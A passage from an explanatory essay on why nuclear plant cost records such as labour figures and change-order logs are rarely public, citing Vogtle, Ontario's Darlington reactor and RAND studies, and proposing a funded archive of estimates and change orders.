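Many of the necessary records exist but aren't public. Spangler and colleagues couldn't measure learning at Vogtle properly because they lacked figures for the labour spent on each task. The plant's owners and contractors should have these figures and could release them now that both reactors are running. China's state-owned nuclear companies could also release their cost data. Private firms are likely to resist, because change orders reveal their prices and sometimes their mistakes. An outside body could collect change-order logs from many firms, as RAND collected plant data for its 1981 study, and publish the results without naming anyone.

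Regulators that set electricity prices can demand more disclosure. World Nuclear News noted that the size of the contingency was unpublished when Ontario approved the first Darlington reactor in May 2025. Ontario Power Generation disclosed it that December in its application to recover the reactor's cost from customers. If the cost exceeds the forecast, the regulator will review whether the extra spending was prudent and could publish the change orders as part of that review.

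Other records may never have existed, and few owners keep the estimates for projects they rejected, the figures their managers sent back to be cut, or the reasons for skipping a test. RAND's analysts interview programme staff partly because official documents don't always capture what those people know. Blickstein and colleagues recommend a permanent, searchable archive of the sources. *CEQuest* reports a similar lack of public datasets for testing language models on construction work. Governments that help fund first-of-a-kind plants could make such an archive a condition of funding, with the original estimate deposited before approval and the change orders released a few years after the plant opens.
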